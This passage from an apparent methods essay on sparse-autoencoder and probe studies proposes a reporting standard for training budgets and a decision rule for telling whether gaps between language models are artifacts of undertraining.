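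The five-point threshold came from a sensible control. The researchers probed the word just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where the two versions don't yet differ in grammar. Accuracy there ranged from 2.6 points below to 1.7 points above that of probes trained on shuffled labels. Shuffled labels show what a probe can achieve by chance, but not what it could learn from an untrained copy of the same model.

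The success rate rose with model size, and the study didn't vary the number of examples to see whether this trend would change. A simple calculation suggests which way any bias would go. Suppose that activations have length d and vary equally in every direction with standard deviation 1, and that the two class averages are a distance s apart. With n examples, divided equally between the classes, the noise in θ has a squared length of about 4d/n, and the expected accuracy is about

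Φ( s² / (2√(s² + 4d/n)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses s = 2.

| Activation length | 1,600 examples | 16,000 examples | Unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 81% | 84% | 84% |
| 5,000 | 69% | 81% | 84% |

Both models separate the two classes equally well, but the one with longer activations looks 12 points worse at 1,600 examples and about 3 points worse at 16,000. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the size of the effect could be quite different. Still, larger models usually have longer activations, so a shortage of examples would probably have put them at a disadvantage. The shortage is therefore unlikely to explain their higher success rates, and more examples might increase their lead.

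If a few SAE features already isolate a concept, a probe trained on those features should need fewer labels than one trained on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, including with scarce labels, and found that apparent gains from SAEs faded against stronger baselines. Baseline quality matters most when labels are scarce. Immer and colleagues found that even a linear probe on BERT overfits if the penalty on its weights is too small, so a poorly tuned probe on raw activations could make SAE features look better than they are.

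## A reporting standard for convergence

Longer training has changed some conclusions drawn with SAEs, crosscoders and probes, but not others. In several cases, the difference had a cause other than undertraining. In the table below, "held" means the difference remained after the check.

| Source | Comparison | Apparent difference | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | SAE widths on Pythia-410M | A width threshold for agreement between seeds | More training | Vanished |
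| Ghosh and colleagues | SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, 5 million and 500 million tokens | Only 2.2% of features shared | 50 million tokens | Shrank (28.9% shared) |
| Zhang and Bowman | Probes on trained and untrained LSTMs | 20.3 points of accuracy | 100 times the labels | Shrank to 3.0 |
| Naihin and Stambler | Cosine and standard SAEs on Qwen3-8B | 8.0 points of explained variance | Ten times the tokens | Shrank to 6.3 |
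| Koriagin and colleagues | 16k and 128k features on Llama-3.1 8B | 3.4 points of explained variance | Ten times the tokens | Grew to 6.7 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B | Pythia's features more reproducible | Five and ten times the tokens | Reversed in one SAE design |
| Brzozowski and Chung | Aligned and standard SAEs on Gemma-2-2B | Better reconstruction | Ten times the tokens | Held |
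| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | SAE seeds on GPT-2 | 10% of features almost never reappear | Ten times the tokens | Held at about 8% |
| Plascencia | SAEs and known artificial features | No SAE found them all | Twice the updates | Held |
| Wang, Ge and colleagues | Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M | Feature correlation 0.319 below perfect | Baselines from a second set of SAEs and a second Pythia | Other cause for 86% of it |
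| Minder and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B and its chat version | 3,176 chat-only features | A different crosscoder loss | Other cause for most |
| Delisle and Tan | Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B | 6% and 92% of top features shared | Removing one dominant direction | Other cause |
| Mehrafarin and colleagues | BERT fine-tuned on two tasks | One task does more damage | Equal fine-tuning data | Other cause |

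Five of these cases compare two trained language models. Only the comparison of Pythia and Qwen varied the tools' training budget, which changed the order but closed no gap. Liu's threshold, the clearest example of a difference that vanished, comes from SAEs on a single model. Undertraining is therefore a documented cause of false differences between dictionaries, but nobody seems to have documented a false difference between two language models that disappeared with longer training, possibly only because few people have looked.

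### Existing proposals

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, asked researchers to report how well SAEs from different seeds agree, as routinely as they report reconstruction and sparsity. Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, PW-MCC. It pairs the n decoder directions aᵢ of one SAE with the directions b of another, using the one-to-one pairing π with the highest total:

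PW-MCC = (1/n) max Σ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|

This is the average the Hungarian algorithm produces, except that the absolute value also counts opposite directions as a match. SAE features can't have negative strengths, so opposite directions do different things, and leaving out the absolute value would be slightly stricter.

The peer-reviewed version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), reports the levels that seven SAE designs reached after 500 million tokens. For each design, the table shows the highest-scoring settings. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and P-Anneal SAEs gradually change the sparsity penalty during training.

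| SAE design | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | 0.790 |
| BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.740 |
| Gated | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| Matryoshka | 0.627 | 0.584 |
| P-Anneal | 0.611 | 0.573 |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 | 0.741 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.474 | 0.572 |

Random dictionaries of the same sizes would score roughly 0.15 on Pythia and 0.09 on Gemma, so all these scores are far above chance. But Pythia scores higher with five designs and Gemma with two, so which language model seems to have more reproducible features can depend on the design. The dictionaries on Gemma were also four times as wide. BatchTopK was still improving on Pythia when training ended, so undertraining may partly explain why it scored lower than TopK.

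This ranking of the designs also conflicts with other results. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds with an L1 penalty than with TopK, and L1 SAEs on GPT-2 had almost no unstable features. This may be because Song and colleagues average over the whole dictionary, and their L1 SAEs had many rare and dead features. In their TopK SAEs on Pythia, matched features that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones. They therefore recommend breaking the score down by how often features fire.

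Matched features with high cosines seem to represent similar things. When a language model rated how similar their written explanations were, pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

Song and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a stable average, but they don't call for extra seeds in every study. In a one-off study with an existing SAE design, longer training may be a better use of the compute. Researchers who choose it should report the lack of extra seeds as a limitation.

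*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* uses four measures that, besides reconstruction and seed agreement, test when features activate and whether they are correct or useful. Ghosh and colleagues advise matching the budget to the claim. A study of reconstruction or test scores may not need the largest budget available, but a study that treats individual features as scientific objects should explicitly check that they are reproducible.

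These are sensible rules for SAEs on one model. Song and colleagues say they didn't systematically study the effect of changing the subject model, and neither they nor Ghosh and colleagues give a rule for deciding whether a gap between two language models is real.

### A proposed standard

The following standard is a new synthesis of these proposals and the cases in the first table. No research group has adopted it or tested it as a whole.

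1. For each subject model, report the tool's training tokens, distinct activations, update steps, width, L0, dead features and seeds, and any scaling or filtering of activations.
2. Report the claimed quantity at three or more budgets, each larger than the last by the same factor.
3. State the matching rule, and repeat the comparison under a second one.
4. Show a seed baseline for both models, and a random baseline.
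5. Test convergence on the claimed quantity itself, and not only on the reconstruction loss.
6. Before the final runs, write down the smallest difference that would matter and the rule for reaching a verdict.

A report should give both tokens and steps because either can mislead without the other. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which uses a base model's SAE to compare differently aligned versions, states a budget of 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048. That is about 98 updates for an SAE with 4,096 features. If the figure was meant to be 200,000 steps, the SAE trained on about 410 million tokens. A step count would settle which is right. Delisle and Tan give enough detail to avoid this problem. They drew 20,000 batches of 4,096 from a pool of 5 million activations, so training used about 82 million activations in total, with each one in the pool used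 about 16 times. A "tokens" column could reasonably list either 5 million or 82 million.

Filtering can matter even more. Delisle and Tan tested Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs whose developers removed extremely large activations during training. On unfiltered text, the SAEs' median error outside the dominant direction was 99 times the ordinary FVU. Removing about 0.8% of activations lowered the ratio to 1.03. Two papers could therefore report very different errors for the same SAE if only one of them filtered activations.

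A matching rule should specify exactly which resource is held equal. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares designs that train on single tokens, pairs of tokens or long sequences, and matches them on the number of activation tokens per step, for a total of about 500 million. The second rule should change whatever is most likely to favour one model. For subject models of different sizes, this is often the dictionary width, so researchers could match once on the number of features and once on the expansion factor. Using a second algorithm to pair features takes less compute but may reveal little. On GPT-2, closest-match and one-to-one pairing produced nearly the same set of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978.

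Both models need a seed baseline because their tools may not be equally reproducible. The right random baseline depends on the claim. For claims about decoder agreement, use of a pair of random dictionaries is appropriate, and *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, reports this baseline next to its seed baseline. For claims about test scores, the right baseline is an SAE with frozen random directions, like those of Korznikov and colleagues. An untrained copy of the subject model is also a useful baseline. SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 had few stable features, although automated interpretability scores could still be high.

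The sixth rule prevents researchers from choosing a threshold after seeing the result. *PhysSAE* wrote its predictions, thresholds and scoring into code and stored a timestamped fingerprint of that code before training any of the networks used for the final test. Plascencia also registered the definitions of success in advance, which makes the failure of all 200 SAEs harder to dismiss.

### A decision rule for the invented gap

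In the invented example with equal floors, the gap in FVU between models A and B was 0.08 at 25 million tokens, 0.02 at 400 million and 0.008 at 2,500 million. These budgets don't rise by a constant factor, but this hardly affects the calculation. Suppose each gap has a standard error of 0.005 from seed noise. Three seeds per model would give about this standard error if FVU had a standard deviation of 0.006 across seeds.

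Fit the line

gap(T) = g + b/√T

where T is the budget in millions of tokens and g is the gap that would remain after unlimited training. If s is the standard error of each gap and x = 1/√T, the standard error of g for n budgets is

s · √(1/n + x̄² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

Let m be the smallest gap that matters, here 0.01. The rule has three verdicts:

- Undertraining artifact: the 95% interval for g lies entirely between −m and m.
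- Remaining difference: the interval lies entirely on one side of zero and extends beyond m or −m.
- Unresolved: anything else.

The three gaps give g = 0 with a standard error of 0.0044, so the interval runs from −0.009 to 0.009 and the verdict is "undertraining artifact". With only the first two budgets, g is still 0, but the interval widens to run from −0.013 to 0.013 and the verdict becomes "unresolved". A researcher who had only those two budgets and didn't fit a line might mistake the gap of 0.02 at 400 million tokens for a real difference, because it is four standard errors from zero.

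But the 1/√T in the formula is an assumption. The next table repeats the fit with 1/T^p for other values of p.

| Exponent p | g and interval, three budgets | g and interval, first two budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −0.030 (−0.043 to −0.016) | −0.040 (−0.062 to −0.018) |
| 1/2 | 0.000 (−0.009 to 0.009) | 0.000 (−0.013 to 0.013) |
| 1 | 0.011 (0.004 to 0.019) | 0.016 (0.006 to 0.026) |

B's SAE stays worse than A's if p = 1 but eventually becomes better if p = 1/4. All three curves pass close enough to the three measured gaps that noise could explain the differences, so we can't tell from the data which curve is right. Measuring at only two budgets is worse, because every exponent then fits perfectly.

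Authors should therefore repeat the fit with several exponents and give an unconditional verdict only if all the curves that fit the data lead to the same one. Here, they should report "an undertraining artifact if the gap falls as 1/√T". They can also make a weaker statement without fitting a curve. At 2,500 million tokens the gap is 0.008, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.018, so the experiment hasn't shown a difference at that budget either.

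The rule can still give a definite result. If B's floor is 0.15 instead of 0.10, the gaps are 0.130, 0.070 and 0.058, and the interval for g lies above zero with all three exponents, so a difference remains. More seeds would also help in the harder case. If four times as many runs halved the standard error and the gaps stayed the same, the curves with p = 1/4 and p = 1 would no longer fit at the 5% level.

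Spacing the budgets by a constant factor r makes it easy to check the exponent. If the gaps are y₁, y₂ and y₃, then

p = ln((y₁ − y₂) / (y₂ − y₃)) / ln r

At 25, 250 and 2,500 million tokens, the invented gaps would be 0.080, 0.025 and 0.008. The first drop is 3.16 times the second, which gives p = 1/2. But with the same seed error, the second drop would be 0.017 ± 0.014, so three budgets give only a rough estimate of p.

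These intervals assume that the standard error is known and that errors at different budgets are independent. But three seeds give a poor estimate of the standard error, and checkpoints from one run share a seed. If the budgets come from checkpoints, it is safer to fit g separately for each pair of runs and see how much g varies across pairs.

A remaining difference also may not be a difference between the models. To count as one, it should keep its sign under the second matching rule and, in cases like the chat-only features, persist under a different loss.

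### What a sweep costs

Song and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens in under two days on one A100. At that rate, training three seeds on each of two models would take up to 12 GPU-days. Separate runs at 5 million and 50 million tokens add only 11% to the token count. A second matching rule may require new SAEs on one of the models, which adds three more sets of runs. The total is about 20 GPU-days, or $960 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, compared with 4 GPU-days for one SAE per model. This estimate applies to subject models up to the size of Gemma-2-2B. Larger models and wider dictionaries cost more, although several SAEs can share the activations from one pass through the subject model.

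Checkpoints saved from the longest run aren't equivalent to finished shorter runs, though saving them seems to take even less compute. Song et al. and Ghosh et al. both start lowering the learning rate after 80% of training. In a 500-million-token run, a checkpoint at 50 million tokens is still at the full learning rate, while a finished 50-million-token run would have lowered it over the last 10 million tokens.

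A high learning rate keeps the weights moving around the best solution. In a simple model with one weight, a quadratic loss and gradient noise of variance s², the average excess loss is about ηs²/4 for a small learning rate η, so lowering the rate reduces the excess. SAEs usually train with a more complicated method, but the same problem arises. In a sweep of raw checkpoints, only the last point benefits from the lower rate. If that helps B's SAE more than A's, the gap will shrink at the last budget even if the additional tokens had no effect.

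The remedy is to branch off from the main run by copying the weights at 40 million tokens and lowering the learning rate in the copy over the next 10 million, while the main run continues. A similar branch from 4 million to 5 million tokens gives the smallest budget, and the two branches together add 2.2% to the token count. Karl Li avoided the problem by keeping the learning rate constant after the warm-up, but SAEs trained that way may differ from those people use.

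Some recipes also vary their settings at the start of training. Ghosh and colleagues raise the L1 penalty gradually over about the first 10 million tokens, so the smallest training budget in such a sweep should be well above that.

### No final dictionary, and the temptation of flat curves

A sweep can't show that an SAE has finished learning, because there may be no final dictionary to reach. On GPT-2, the share of stable features was still growing at 10 billion tokens. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) cites a study by Leask and colleagues that matched features across dictionary widths and found no canonical set. More training can also make features worse. In an experiment by Song and colleagues with artificial features, an L1 SAE's agreement with the true features peaked at 0.72 and then fell to 0.63.

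The decision rule avoids part of this problem because it tests the gap between two SAEs, which can stay the same while both SAEs keep changing. But g is only extrapolated from the fitted curve, so authors should state the tested range of budgets next to the verdict.

Some people also argue that demanding stable features could discourage exploration. Song and colleagues accept features from a single run as useful for exploring a model, but want measured stability to support claims about causes or safety. That distinction seems reasonable, since an exploratory paper can avoid claiming that one model has a feature and another lacks it.

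A harder problem is that a measure can meet a convergence standard simply by not changing as training continues. RAVEL barely works on Pythia-160M, so its curve there is flat, and a count of false chat-only features could also stay flat. Researchers could also meet the standard by choosing a narrow dictionary that converges quickly, or token budgets too close together to show much change, such as 100, 110 and 121 million.

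Three precautions make this harder: the largest budget should be at least 16 times the smallest, the sweep should use the same width as the claim, and authors should judge any change during the sweep against the gap between the trained SAE and the random baseline. Journals and reviewers would also have to accept "unresolved" as a proper result. Otherwise, authors whose curve is still rising have a reason to leave it out.

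### A minimum version for small laboratories

Several parts of the standard need no extra training. Any laboratory can publish the training record, count dead features, calculate a random baseline for decoder agreement and write down a margin in advance.

A small laboratory could run the sweep by training one SAE per model at T/16, T/4 and T tokens, and repeating only the T run with a second seed. This takes 2.3 times as many tokens as a single run at T, so a group with enough compute for one 500-million-token SAE per model would set T at about 216 million. Giving up the longer run is worthwhile if the paper's main claim is a comparison, because readers can't tell from a single pair of SAEs whether the gap is still changing or how much of it is seed noise.

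Two seeds per model are too few for a useful interval around g. Researchers can still report the gap at T, whether it grew or shrank, and whether it is clearly larger than the differences between seeds. The claim should then include the budget, for example "at 216 million tokens, the SAE on model B leaves more variance unexplained". If a second matching rule would take too much compute, they can say which model the first rule probably favours.

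Groups that use only public SAEs usually can't run a sweep, but they should at least choose SAEs with the same design and training recipe. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that features for single tokens were 46 times rarer in Llama Scope's SAEs than in Gemma Scope's on models of similar size. Features from different SAE families also behaved differently on the same base model, so the gap can't be taken as a difference between Llama and Gemma.

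Training linear probes on saved activations takes little compute, so probe studies can meet the full standard by using 250, 1,000 and 4,000 labels, with several random samples of each size. Zhu and colleagues suggest repeating a small pilot study, or rotating its training and test data through six folds. If the two models keep scoring almost the same, there may be no difference for more labels to reveal.
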